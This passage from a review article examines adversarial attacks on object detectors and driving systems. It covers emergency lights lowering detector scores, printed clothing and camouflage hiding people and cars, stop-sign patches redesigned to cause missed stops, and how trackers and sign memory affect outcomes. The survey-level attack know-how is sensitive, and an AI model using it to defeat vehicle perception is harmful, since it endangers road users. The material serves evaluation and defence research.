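
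Fabricated boxes also make a high score weaker evidence that an object is present. The test by Oksuz and colleagues, which rejects images without high scores, would accept an image full of high-scoring false boxes. Recalibration would also fail to separate these boxes from real ones with the same score.

### How the measure changes the result

A low mAP can have several causes, so it is a poor measure of how many objects disappeared. *BadDet+* (2026) gives an example from backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with training so that a certain pattern later triggers errors. An earlier backdoor attack, UBA, reduced mAP to 4.89 on FCOS and to 0.19 on DINO, a transformer detector. Both values are very low, but the attack hid only 28.65% of objects on FCOS, compared with 97.88% on DINO. mAP can be this low even when objects still have correct boxes. For example, if an image contains one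 object and its correct box ranks below 19 false ones, precision at that box is 1/20, so the average precision is 0.05.

An attack success rate avoids this problem by counting only the error that the attacker wants. However, researchers define it differently for each aim, so rates for different aims are not comparable. Chow and colleagues measure the share of objects that disappear in a vanishing attack, but the share of images with at least one extra box in a fabrication attack. *DETOUR* (2026), another study of backdoor attacks, also uses separate formulas for objects that disappear and false objects that appear.

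Cao and colleagues argue that even the usual success rate for vanishing attacks is too high. A person counts as hidden if no box reaches an IoU of 0.5, although the detector may have split one box into several smaller ones or drawn a box around only the upper body. They reason that a car would probably still brake for such a box, so they propose counting a person as hidden only if no box touches them at all.

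Cao and colleagues' "practical" success rate then counts images in which at least one person is hidden, instead of counting people, which makes the measure more lenient again. If an attack hides each person with a probability of 20%, independently of the others, it succeeds on 67% of images with five people. The practical rate is sometimes higher than the ordinary one in their results. For example, an earlier patch designed and tested on YOLOv5 scored 40.8% on the practical measure and 35.9% on the ordinary one. The strict test can also understate an attack's success, since in a crowd the box around a neighbour may touch a person whom the detector has missed.

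Some researchers report the scores themselves. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of patches that hide cars in aerial images, measures attacks mainly by the mean confidence over all real objects. This needs no threshold, but it does not show how many objects a user would lose at a given threshold. For example, the mean is 0.45 if an attack lowers every car's score to 0.45, and also if it lowers half of the scores to 0 and leaves the rest at 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 removes all of the cars in the first case and half of them in the second.

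The choice of confidence threshold can decide whether an attack counts as successful. In *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, a 2024 study of attacks on YOLOv8, the detector returned no boxes for one altered image at a threshold of 0.50, which the researchers counted as a 100% success rate. At 0.25, the detector still returned boxes for the same image, though they no longer fitted the objects well.

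## Interference filmed by real cameras

An attacker who has to work through a camera has much less control than one who can alter the image file, which reaches the detector exactly as designed. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) reviews 94 physical attacks, in which the attacker can change objects and their surroundings but has no access to the camera's data. Lighting, distance, bent surfaces and the camera itself change the attacker's pattern before the detector processes it. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues add that researchers have studied physical attacks less than digital ones because physical attacks are harder to carry out.

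Filmed tests also cover unintentional interference. For example, the flashing lights on a police car can lower a detector's score for that car.

### A parked car with emergency lights

In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) filmed parked cars with emergency lights on the roof, first with the lights off and then on. They used the cameras of seven driver-assistance systems. Two of the systems, one in a 2023 Tesla Model 3 and one from an unnamed maker, can steer and control speed at the same time. The other five are off-the-shelf devices that warn drivers when they leave their lane. They then ran four public detectors trained on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, on every frame: YOLOv9 (or YOLOv3 in some tests), SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN.

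The Tesla's front camera recorded a stationary white Honda Civic for 30 seconds. During the first 15 seconds, with the lights off, the detectors' scores for the car stayed above 0.9. When the lights came on, the scores rose and fell, and those of YOLOv9, SSD and Faster R-CNN dropped below 0.4 at times. A program with a threshold of 0.5 would have missed the car in those frames and detected it in others.

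All seven cameras and a smartphone then each filmed a car with blue lights for a minute. SSD's scores again fell below 0.4 when the lights were on. With the lights off, the scores were steadier in most recordings but still unstable for some cameras.

The largest drop in the study comes from two frames of a Tesla recording. SSD gave the car a score of 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with the lights on. If the scores are read as probabilities, the odds that a car is there fall from 49 to 1 in favor to 32 to 1 against, a change by a factor of about 1,600. In the earlier example, shifting a logit from +2 to −2 changed the odds by a factor of 55. Feldman and colleagues picked the two frames to illustrate the effect, so they don't show how often a score falls this far.

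To find out whether the flashes caused the drops, the researchers applied a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into regular oscillations, to the scores from a one-minute video. All four detectors' scores had a peak at about 1.3 cycles per second (1.3 Hz) when the lights were on, but not when they were off. The signal from a light sensor pointed at blue emergency lights in a laboratory also had a peak at about 1.3 Hz. This is strong evidence that the flashes caused the drops, because a passing car or a slow change in exposure is unlikely to repeat at the same rate as the lights.

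At 1.3 Hz, one cycle lasts about 0.77 seconds, or about 18 frames at this test camera's 24 frames per second. The detector therefore gets both good and bad frames within each second. The frames are also not independent trials, because thirty seconds of video contain 720 frames but only about 39 flash cycles, all showing the same car in the same place.

A score can oscillate without falling below the detection threshold. Feldman and colleagues recorded 14 flash patterns, seven from blue lights and seven from red-and-blue lights, and counted how often the car's score exceeded each threshold. With the blue lights, Faster R-CNN still detected the car in 90% of frames at a threshold of 0.9, even though its scores had followed the rhythm of blue lights in the previous test. With the red-and-blue lights, about 20% of its scores were below 0.4. A lower threshold would detect the car in some of those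 frames but, as the researchers point out, would also produce more false alarms. They did not measure how many.

### Darkness, distance and camera settings

Low scores required both flashing lights and darkness. Feldman and colleagues placed a phone five metres from a grey Ford Fiesta and filmed ten videos at 15-minute intervals as daylight faded, with the lights on in one series and off in another. All four detectors kept high scores in daylight, and in the dark when the lights were off. With the lights on, Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in the brightest video and 0.59 in complete darkness, so a threshold of 0.5 would still have kept the car in every frame. The severity of the effect therefore varies with the combination of camera, lights and detector.

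The researchers filmed the car from 3, 5, 10, 20 and 30 metres, and Faster R-CNN's average score was highest at 10 metres. In the worst frames from 3 and 30 metres, it did not detect the car at all. They explain that at close range the lights saturate much of the picture, while at long range the glare hides a car that fills less than 1% of the frame. A vehicle travelling at 100 km/h covers 30 metres in about a second, so a car on a motorway would need to detect obstacles from farther away than the test covered.

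At least with Faster R-CNN and the phone, longer exposures made the scores less stable under interference, higher light sensitivity (ISO) made them more stable, and the frame rate made no difference. Longer exposure and higher ISO both brighten the whole picture, so if the phone held its other settings fixed, overexposure alone can't explain their opposite effects. The study offers no other explanation.

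The oscillation appeared with white, silver, yellow and red cars. Blue, yellow and red lights all widened the range of scores, and the range widened at each of five viewing angles. The difference between the blue and the red-and-blue sets therefore probably comes from something other than colour, such as brightness or the flash pattern.

### Three trackers

Some driver-assistance systems pass detections to a tracker, a program that links boxes in successive frames and could in principle keep following an object through a few bad frames. Feldman and colleagues ran three trackers, OC-SORT, DeepSORT and ByteTrack, on Faster R-CNN's detections from a one-minute video. The scores rose and fell in response to the lights in the same way with and without a tracker, and the researchers conclude that tracking does not make up for the lost detections.

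The test is limited evidence about whether the trackers helped, because they link boxes and do not normally recalculate their scores. A graph of the scores would look much the same even if a tracker had helped. Measuring how long each tracker kept the car's position while detections were missing would be more direct. The test also used only one detector, and its video probably showed blue lights, which caused Faster R-CNN to lose few detections in the separate test of flash patterns.

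### A proposed repair

Existing software for removing lens flare did not help much. Feldman and colleagues tried four methods on YouTube videos of emergency vehicles. None raised Faster R-CNN's average score above the 0.63 it reached without treatment, and the best raised YOLOv3's only from 0.50 to 0.51. Three of the four methods also took more than 40 milliseconds per image, which is too slow for a camera that delivers 30 frames per second.

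Their own proposal, Caracetamol, processes each frame in four steps:

1. A filter removes the glare of emergency lights from the frame.
2. A retrained copy of the detector processes the filtered frame.
3. The original detector processes the unfiltered frame.
4. The system combines both lists of detections.

The detector needed retraining because BDD100K, the driving dataset the researchers used, has no night images with emergency lights. They added artificial lights to about 27,500 of its night images, using a short script for one version and a neural network trained on real footage for another. The table covers detectors retrained with the scripted lights. It shows their average scores on the YouTube videos and the share of their detections above three thresholds.

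| Detector | Treatment | Average score | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | none | 0.50 | 51% | 33% | 24% |
| YOLOv3 | filter only | 0.48 | 46% | 25% | 17% |
| YOLOv3 | retraining only | 0.54 | 89% | 1% | 0% |
| YOLOv3 | both | 0.71 | 100% | 63% | 7% |
| Faster R-CNN | none | 0.63 | 71% | 44% | 28% |
| Faster R-CNN | filter only | 0.63 | 71% | 44% | 28% |
| Faster R-CNN | retraining only | 0.80 | 91% | 76% | 62% |
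| Faster R-CNN | both | 0.81 | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| SSD | none | 0.49 | 47% | 31% | 23% |
| SSD | filter only | 0.46 | 39% | 23% | 16% |
| SSD | retraining only | 0.40 | 27% | 15% | 11% |
| SSD | both | 0.56 | 56% | 31% | 21% |

On its own, the filter did not help any detector. Retraining accounted for nearly all of Faster R-CNN's gain, while YOLOv3 needed both retraining and the filter. SSD improved only a little. The choice of artificial lights also mattered. With the filter and the network-generated lights, YOLOv3 averaged 0.48, slightly less than with no treatment.

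Treatment also reduced the gap between YOLOv3's lowest and highest scores from 0.69 to 0.23. This helps at a threshold of 0.5, which every detection now passes, but hurts at 0.8, which only 7% pass, compared with 24% before.

Higher scores don't always mean better detection, but Feldman and colleagues judged the repair by confidence alone and did not report false alarms. A detector that gave everything a higher score, including empty road, would also do well by this measure. Combining the two lists keeps all of the original detector's correct boxes and false alarms, and may add new false alarms from the retrained copy. The published scores are for the retrained detectors with and without the filter, not for the combined list. The filter is fast, adding about 5 milliseconds per frame on the slower of two graphics cards. We won't know whether the repair makes a car safer until someone measures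 misses and false alarms at a fixed threshold.

### What this means for the Tesla crashes

Feldman and colleagues started from 16 documented crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. Their study does not establish what caused the crashes, and the footage from them is not public. The researchers had no access to Tesla's detector, so they ran public detectors on footage they recorded with a Tesla. They did not test any other carmaker's detector. A carmaker may have trained its detector on many night scenes with emergency lights, which would make it less sensitive to them, or on few.

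Other causes of the collisions are possible. Investigators had already named driver distraction as a primary cause, and Feldman and colleagues point out that someone would also have to explain why the cars' radar did not prevent the collisions. The US road safety agency NHTSA told them it was aware of some driver-assistance systems that had "not responded appropriately" to flashing emergency lights. This supports the general concern, but NHTSA did not name the systems or attribute the failures to confidence scores. Tesla replied that adversarial changes to the environment were outside the scope of its programme for reporting security flaws.

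The finding about public detectors does not depend on the crashes. Ordinary lights, not designed to mislead anyone, repeatedly lowered the confidence scores for a clearly present car from above 0.9 to below 0.4.

### Light, sound and projected objects

Emergency lights change only the light that reaches the camera, not the car's body. Feldman and colleagues warn that an attacker could use such lights on purpose, for instance from the roadside, but they did not film this case. They measured the score of the car carrying the lights, so their results do not show how much the score of a nearby pedestrian or another car would fall.

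Feldman and colleagues cite work in which projections, infrared light and laser beams triggered unwanted reactions from cars with commercial driver-assistance systems. They also list a study of acoustic interference with cameras. A car's reaction alone does not show how the detector scored an object. If a car fails to brake, the detector may have scored the obstacle too low, or a later part of the system may have ignored a good detection.

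Projections can also make a detector report an object that is not there. If someone projects a picture of a pedestrian onto a road, the camera records a shape with many of the features that the detector has learned to associate with people. A high score would then be reasonable as a judgement of the image, even though nobody is standing there. The same is true of a photograph of a person on a billboard. A single camera image often contains little information about whether a shape has depth.

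### Printed clothing

Patterns on clothing have to work while the fabric folds and the wearer moves. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) used a surveillance camera to film people in printed garments. The camera hung 3 metres above the ground indoors and 5 metres outdoors, where it looked down on people at angles between about 10 and 45 degrees. The researchers had designed the pattern with full access to YOLOv5n, a small version of YOLOv5. They counted a detection as failed if the class was wrong or if the score or the IoU was 0.5 or less.

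YOLOv5n's average score was 0.84 in 525 images of people in ordinary clothes and 0.39 in 525 images of people in the printed garments. The score fell below 0.5 in 392 (74.7%) of the printed-garment images. Most scores in these images were spread between 0 and 0.6, so the typical result was a large drop rather than a score of zero.

Huang and colleagues also recorded ten videos, five indoors and five outdoors, of people making six kinds of movement. They compared their pattern with three earlier designs: AdvReal, whose designers simulated wrinkles and lighting; AdvTexture, which covers the whole garment; and NatPatch, which looks more natural. When people wore ordinary clothes, the detector found them in 100% of cases, with average scores between 0.89 and 0.93.

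| Movement | Average score, AdvSerial | People found, AdvSerial | People found, AdvReal | People found, AdvTexture | People found, NatPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | 0.18 | 7.5% | 12.5% | 16.8% | 72.9% |
| Standing | 0.21 | 8.7% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 75.4% |
| Turning | 0.25 | 17.6% | 23.4% | 21.7% | 79.2% |
| Running | 0.26 | 15.8% | 41.8% | 48.9% | 82.5% |
| Swinging the arms | 0.34 | 29.3% | 52.2% | 61.3% | 88.7% |
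| Walking | 0.39 | 35.6% | 57.4% | 53.3% | 85.3% |

The result for ordinary clothes rules out the camera's height and the movements as causes of the misses, but it does not show how much any busy print would lower the scores. NatPatch gives a rough idea of how little a printed pattern can affect detection, but it was also designed to mislead detectors. A garment with a random pattern would have been a better comparison.

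Huang and colleagues attribute the weaker results for walking and arm swinging to body movement, which hides parts of the pattern and exposes limbs that the detector recognises. This explanation fits the result for standing, but running also involves large movements, and the detector found only 15.8% of people who were running. With only ten videos, differences between recordings may explain part of the ranking.

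In a separate test, a person walked from 5 to 30 metres away from the camera. In good light, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 mostly gave the person in printed clothes a score below 0.5, and YOLOv5 detected them only occasionally. Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR were more reliable at close range but also got worse with distance. In poor light, the range of stable detection shrank by 2 to 5 metres even when the person wore ordinary clothes, and the printed pattern shortened it further. Some misses in poor light or at long range would therefore have happened without the attack, as in the earlier tests of distribution shift.

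Success also depended on the viewing direction. From 3 metres away, patterns designed for YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 hid the person from most directions, but their success rate dropped almost to zero in a few sectors behind the person. The pattern for YOLOv5 worked in more than 80% of cases from the front and sides and was weaker at some angles from behind. A success rate averaged over all directions would not show these differences. Huang and colleagues recommend overlapping cameras because one camera may detect a person whom another misses.

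Drones view people from many heights and distances. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VFACamou*, printed a camouflage pattern on a long-sleeved shirt and trousers and filmed one wearer from a drone, varying the wearer's posture, direction and distance. They designed the pattern for Faster R-CNN and tested it on five detectors at several confidence thresholds. They conclude that it remained effective outdoors, but they publish the filmed results only as a graph. The percentages in their tables, such as 93.02% for Faster R-CNN and 66.10% for YOLOv8, come from digital tests.

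Yan and colleagues calculate the filmed success rate as

1 − (frames in which the detector finds the person) / (all frames).

The formula counts every missed frame as a success for the attack. A person filmed from far above may be only a few pixels tall, and the detector might miss them in ordinary clothes too. The conditional rate that Liang and colleagues used for pasted patches excludes such frames.

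The success rate also combines different kinds of failure. Yan and colleagues argue that lowering the score is not enough if the detector still draws an accurate box around the person, so they designed the pattern to remove any box that overlaps the person, has the class "person" and scores above the threshold. A box can drop out of the count because its score fell, it moved or its class changed. The success rate does not show which of these happened, even though a well-placed box with the wrong label gives a camera operator more information than no box.

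### A camouflaged model car

Covering a full-size vehicle with printed film is expensive, so Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a 1:18 scale model car in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*. A 4.5-metre car is 25 centimetres long at that scale, and from one metre away the model looks as large as the real car would from 18 metres. The researchers wrapped the model in printed matte film and photographed it from different angles and distances and in different conditions. They counted an attack as successful when a detector's score for the car was below 0.5.

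The researchers designed the camouflage with full access to four detectors. In the photographs, it succeeded against these four in 65.71% of cases, compared with 72.76% for a wider group of convolutional networks and 70.63% for a wider group of vision transformers. The lower rate for the original four is unexpected, since attacks usually work best on the models they were designed for. These four may be harder to mislead than the average model in the other groups.

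The result shows that a painted surface can lower scores on several kinds of detector at once, which matters because a real attacker may not know which detector is in use. It is less certain how far the result applies to full-size cars, because a model car has simpler surfaces and does not collect rain or dirt or move at speed past the camera. Liu and colleagues do not state how many photographs they took or from what distances, so a reader cannot check whether the figures justify two decimal places. They show example scores for the model car without camouflage, but not how often the detectors missed it.

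### From the computer to the camera

Huang and Liu and their colleagues both tested their patterns on rendered images before they filmed them. The table compares the success rates.

| Object and detector | Study | Digital success | Filmed success | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in printed clothes, YOLOv5n | Huang and colleagues | 89.9% | 74.7% | 15.2 |
| Model car, four known detectors | Liu and colleagues | 76.8% | 65.7% | 11.1 |
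| Model car, convolutional networks | Liu and colleagues | 82.1% | 72.8% | 9.3 |
| Model car, vision transformers | Liu and colleagues | 80.0% | 70.6% | 9.4 |

The filmed attacks were weaker than the digital ones in every row, but still more than four fifths as successful. In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) found that a printed pattern lowered the licence plate detector's average score by 17.8% when filmed and by 23.4% when pasted into photographs, so most of the score remained in both cases.

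One reason for the difference is loss of detail. A pattern that covers 240 by 240 pixels in a picture taken from 5 metres covers about 40 by 40 from 30 metres. Each pixel then averages 36 of the earlier ones, which removes fine details that the attack may depend on. Printing also changes colours, and fabric bends the pattern differently in each frame. However, the person shrinks too, which leaves the detector less evidence that anyone is there. This may be why the printed clothes in Huang and colleagues' test stayed effective as the wearer walked away.

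Another reason is that simulated scenes differ from real ones. Liu and colleagues attribute their loss of about 10 points mainly to this, because the streets in their driving simulator did not match the places where they photographed the model. Huang and colleagues' simulated and filmed results also differed. In a simulation in which the camera moved in an arc over the person, their pattern succeeded in at least 95% of frames from behind. In the filmed test, patterns of the same design failed at some angles from behind. The comparison is inexact because the two tests varied the camera position differently, but the simulated results did not predict those failures.

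Designers can reduce the loss by including more variation when they create the pattern. When Yan and colleagues rendered people at several sizes during design, their pattern succeeded in 93.02% of cases in a digital test with varied poses, compared with 58.96% without this step. Part of the difference between digital and filmed results therefore arises because filming conditions vary more, and a more varied digital test would show some of it in advance.

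Success rates on film can also exceed digital ones. In Huang and colleagues' digital comparison, AdvTexture hid 40% of people from YOLOv2. On film, it hid between 39% and 92% of people from YOLOv5n, depending on how they moved. The detectors and images differ, so these figures do not prove that filming strengthened the pattern, but they show that a digital result on one detector can be a poor predictor of a filmed result on another.

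The filmed experiments also differ in how the score changes over time. Emergency lights lower it for only part of each flash cycle, so a program that looks at several frames will still receive some good detections. Printed clothing stays in view, and a standing person whose average score is 0.21 may go undetected for much longer. An average score or success rate does not show this difference. If a detector misses a car in 20% of the frames in a one-minute video, the missed frames may be scattered throughout or may form an unbroken 12 seconds.

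## Tests of trackers and driving systems when detections fail

The danger from 12 seconds of misses depends on how the car uses each frame's detections. In the simplest design, the score controls the brakes directly. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a simulated car that drives at 85 km/h and brakes once its score for a stop sign passes a threshold. The car stopped at an ordinary sign but drove past one with an adversarial pattern.

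Driving software usually has other steps between the detector and the brakes. A tracker follows each object over time, a planner decides how to drive, and a controller operates the brakes and steering. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) therefore distinguishes model-level tests, which measure only the detector's output, from system-level tests, which measure what the car does.

### How a tracker remembers an object

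A tracker keeps a record of each object's position and speed, called a track. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, describe the usual procedure in driving systems. For every new frame, the tracker takes three steps:

1. It predicts where each tracked object should be now, based on its last position and speed.
2. It compares the predicted boxes with the detector's boxes, usually by IoU, and pairs those that fit best.
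3. It corrects the position and speed of each track that has found a box.

Two settings control when the tracker creates and deletes tracks. The hit count is the number of frames in which the detector must find a new object before the tracker creates a track, which filters out brief false alarms. The reserved age is the number of frames a track can go without a matching box before the tracker deletes it, which keeps the track through brief misses. A recommended configuration at 30 frames per second is a hit count of 6 frames and a reserved age of 60.

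With this configuration, an attack that only hides an object must hide it for 60 frames in a row. Jia and colleagues conclude that the attack needs a success rate of over 98%, because hiding the object in 59 of 60 frames is not enough. If each frame were an independent trial, a 98.3% success rate would produce 60 successes in a row only 36% of the time. But misses in real video tend to come in runs. Scattered misses may never break the track, but 12 seconds of continuous misses is six times as long as the tracker keeps a track without detections.

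### ByteTrack's second round

Many trackers discard low-scoring boxes before matching. *ByteTrack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) shows a person whose score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and then to 0.1 as something blocks the view. A tracker with a threshold of 0.5 loses this person, although the detector still outputs a usable box.

ByteTrack first matches tracks with boxes that score above a threshold, 0.6 by default, then tries to match the remaining tracks with the low-scoring boxes. The second round uses only a box's overlap with the track's predicted position, because the appearance of a blurred or partly hidden object is unreliable. ByteTrack treats low-scoring boxes that match no track as background and discards them. An object's recent path is therefore extra evidence that a low-scoring box is real.

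On a standard tracking benchmark, ByteTrack's method confused identities 159 times, compared with 291 for SORT, a simpler tracker that matches only once. The 2025 survey *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* describes ByteTrack and its successors as central to current trackers. These comparisons used ordinary video without attacks.

The published algorithm has no minimum score for the second round, but a detector normally removes its lowest-scoring boxes before the tracker receives them. The table is based on ByteTrack's default settings and a detector with Ultralytics' default threshold of 0.25.

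| Score in the current frame | Object with an existing track | Object without a track |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | matched in the first round | starts a new track |
| 0.30 | matched in the second round if the box is near the predicted position | starts no track |
| 0.03 | detector discards the box, track is lost | starts no track |

A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 may therefore leave no gap in the tracker's output. But if the score falls to 0.03, which SSD gave the car in one frame with emergency lights, the tracker has no box to match. A lower detector threshold would let that box through, but it would also let through many background boxes, and the tracker might match one of those instead if it lay close enough to the predicted position.

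The second round helps only objects that already have a track. People walking in the printed clothes that Huang and colleagues tested had an average score of 0.39, so ByteTrack might rarely start a track for them. The second round is more likely to help with a car that switches on its emergency lights after the tracker has found it.

### One second without a box

ByteTrack keeps a lost track for 30 frames. At 30 frames per second, that is one second, during which a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) covers 15 metres. A reserved age of 60 frames is two seconds, during which the same car covers 30 metres.

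A tracker can keep a lost track without reporting it. ByteTrack stores lost tracks so that a returning object gets its old identity back, but it does not output their boxes in the meantime. A planner that reads only this output loses the object in the first frame without a match. A stored track directly helps the car to brake only if the tracker continues to report the object's predicted position, as some other trackers do.

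One cycle of the flashing lights in the last section lasted about 0.77 seconds, or 23 frames at 30 frames per second, so a car whose score recovers in every cycle would return before ByteTrack deleted its track. The car could still disappear from the output during part of each cycle, but Feldman and colleagues' graphs of tracker scores could not show this.

A predicted position also becomes less accurate over time, which is one reason not to keep tracks for too long. If the tracker assumes a constant speed and the vehicle ahead brakes at 6 m/s², the prediction is wrong by 3 metres after one second and by 12 metres after two. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists much shorter settings for how long two open driving systems keep a track, 6 frames for Baidu Apollo and 5 for Autoware. At 20 frames per second, 6 frames last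 0.3 seconds, in which a vehicle moving at 15 m/s travels 4.5 metres.

### Hidden stop signs and missed stops

Wang and colleagues tested whether attacks that hide stop signs from a detector also make a car drive past them. They printed signs with patterns from three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) and filmed them from 45 down to 4 metres away. They measured how often the detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. A simulated car then approached a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph (40, 48 or 56 km/h), and the simulator dropped detections at random to match the measured rates. The car had a tracker, a planner from Baidu Apollo and a standard controller.

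The attacks hid the sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames, depending on the attack and the detector. But at speeds where the car reliably stopped for an unaltered sign, it never crossed the stop line despite the attacks.

The attacks mostly hid the sign at distances where the car did not yet have to brake. Stopping from a speed v at a constant deceleration a takes a distance of

v² / (2a),

which is about 15 metres at 48 km/h and 6 m/s². SIB hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 53.1% of frames overall, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found it in 90.4%. If a tracker forgets an object after six misses in a row, and each frame has a 9.6% chance of a miss, the chance that any given six frames are all misses is less than one in a million.

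The highest success rate, 71.2% for RP2 against YOLOv2, is also a misleading measure of the attack. It is an average over all nine distance ranges, and YOLOv2 did not detect even the unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

The simulation may also make the tracker look more resilient than it is. It dropped detections independently in each frame, so the long runs of misses that can occur in real video were less likely.

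### Losing the sign before the braking point

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the patches for the distances that matter to the driving system. To cause a missed stop, a patch has to make the tracker lose the sign before the car reaches the last point where it can brake in time. The table compares the original and redesigned patches. The original ones caused no missed stops at any speed shown.

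| Detector | Frames hidden, original | Frames hidden, redesigned | Missed stops, redesigned, 40 km/h | 48 km/h | 56 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 100% | not counted | not counted |
| YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 40% | 100% | not counted |
| YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The result for YOLOv5 at 40 km/h required a further change to the patch. Each percentage comes from only ten runs, so a true rate of about 75% could still produce a result of 100%.

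The average share of frames in which a patch hides the sign is a poor guide to how often it causes a missed stop. The redesigned patch for YOLOv5 hid the sign in 62.3% of frames and caused a missed stop in every run at 56 km/h. The original patch for YOLOv2 hid it in more frames, 71.2%, but caused no missed stops, although it was tested at a lower speed.

The original patches also caused missed stops under some settings. With YOLOv5 at 56 km/h and gentler braking of 3.4 m/s², the original patch caused missed stops in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. With braking at 6 m/s², it caused no missed stops with either tracker's settings. A car braking at the gentler rate has to start braking about 36 metres before the line instead of 20. The patch hid the sign in every frame from 35 to 40 metres away, but in only 11.8% of frames from 20 to 25 metres.

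Results were worse for pedestrians than for stop signs. Collisions occurred in about 47% of simulated runs with an existing printed T-shirt pattern and in about 82% with a redesigned version. Wang and colleagues give no collision rate for an ordinary T-shirt, so it is uncertain how many of these collisions the patterns caused.

### Three frames that mislead a tracker

Even a very short attack can have lasting effects if it hides the correct box and puts a shifted one in its place. In Jia and colleagues' attack, the tracker matches the slightly shifted box to the same object and calculates a false speed from it. When the detector recovers, the real object is no longer where the tracker predicts it will be.

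With the recommended settings, the object then needs six frames of detections to get a new track, and the false track can survive for up to 60 frames. A car at 15 m/s covers 3 metres in six frames and 30 metres in 60. The attack can therefore make a parked car seem to move into the lane, or make a car ahead seem to leave it.

Jia and colleagues tested this attack with full access to YOLOv3 on 20 short driving videos, which they selected by hand from a random sample of 100. They counted an attack as successful if the object no longer matched its track when the attack ended, and they did not test whether a car would have crashed. The attack succeeded in nearly 100% of cases when it altered three consecutive frames, or a tenth of a second of video. Attacks that only hid the object for the same time succeeded in at most 25%. The researchers altered the video files directly, whereas *ControlLoc*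 (2024) applies this type of attack in the physical world.

### Recent tests with the whole driving loop

Requiring several detections before a car reacts protects it from false alarms but can make it more vulnerable to missed detections. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) simulated a car that prepares to stop only after detecting the stop sign in at least three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. Without an attack, the car stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With an adversarial patch on the sign and no defence, it missed stops more often as speed increased.

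At 40 km/h, the car missed more than half of its stops even when Wu and colleagues weakened the patch by partly matching its brightness to the surroundings. When they matched the brightness fully, the car still missed more than 10%. A faster car has fewer frames in which to make three detections. At 20 frames per second, the car covers the last 20 metres in 72 frames at 20 km/h and in 36 frames at 40 km/h.

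The group also filmed a printed patch outdoors from a car. The patch had no effect from 20 to 12 metres away, but it hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in all frames between 8 and 4 metres. A system that stores detections from the first part of the approach could still stop for the sign, while one that uses only the latest frames might not.

*RACF* (2026) counts a test as successful only if the car brakes and stops at a safe distance, because braking too late can be as dangerous as not braking. The patch in these tests appears after the car has reliably detected the stop sign, and it stays active while the car needs to brake. The outcome therefore depends on how long the attack lasts compared with the system's reaction time.

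Later parts of the driving software can stop a detection error or let it through. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tests attacks on lidar data that cars share with each other. It involves no camera scores, but the steps after detection are similar. The attack altered only every other frame. In two of the published examples, hiding a vehicle at the edge of the lane led to collisions at 12 to 14 km/h. In a third, the car detected the hidden vehicle again in an unaltered frame. In a fourth, a vehicle falsely appeared to cut in, but so far ahead that the planner did not brake.

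Automatic emergency braking can add protection if it does not depend on the same detections. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) therefore emphasises independent sensors. It also warns that a car's safety features can conflict.

### Traffic signs in commercial cars

Carmakers rarely publish their detection software, so outside researchers have to test the finished car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that adversarial signs consistently fooled the sign recognition of one commercial car. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). They do not say which four, but they list five candidates, one each from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai.

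The cars drove at 5 mph (8 km/h) towards a stop sign or a speed-limit sign on the roof of a car park. The researchers had no access to the cars' own models, so they used the RP2, SIB and FTE attacks to design patches against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. An attack succeeded if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it. The cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run.

Two of the 30 combinations of car, sign and patch worked in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original studies transferred the same attacks to other models. Both successes were against stop-sign recognition in the same car.

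One possible reason is that some cars keep a detected sign in memory much longer than a tracker keeps an object. Wang and colleagues displayed a sign in front of each parked car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the sign's location. Three of the four cars still responded after 60 seconds as if the sign were there. These cars apparently keep a sign in memory until they have passed its location.

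To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed every time the car could detect and remember it. Suppose there are m such opportunities on the approach, and the attack succeeds in each with probability f. If the opportunities are independent, the sign stays hidden with probability

f^m,

whereas an attack that makes a false sign appear needs only one success and works with probability

1 − (1 − f)^m.

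With f = 50% and five opportunities, hiding works in 3% of cases and a false sign appears in 97%. Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula, with f varying by distance, to filmed attacks designed with full access to the detector.

| Attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

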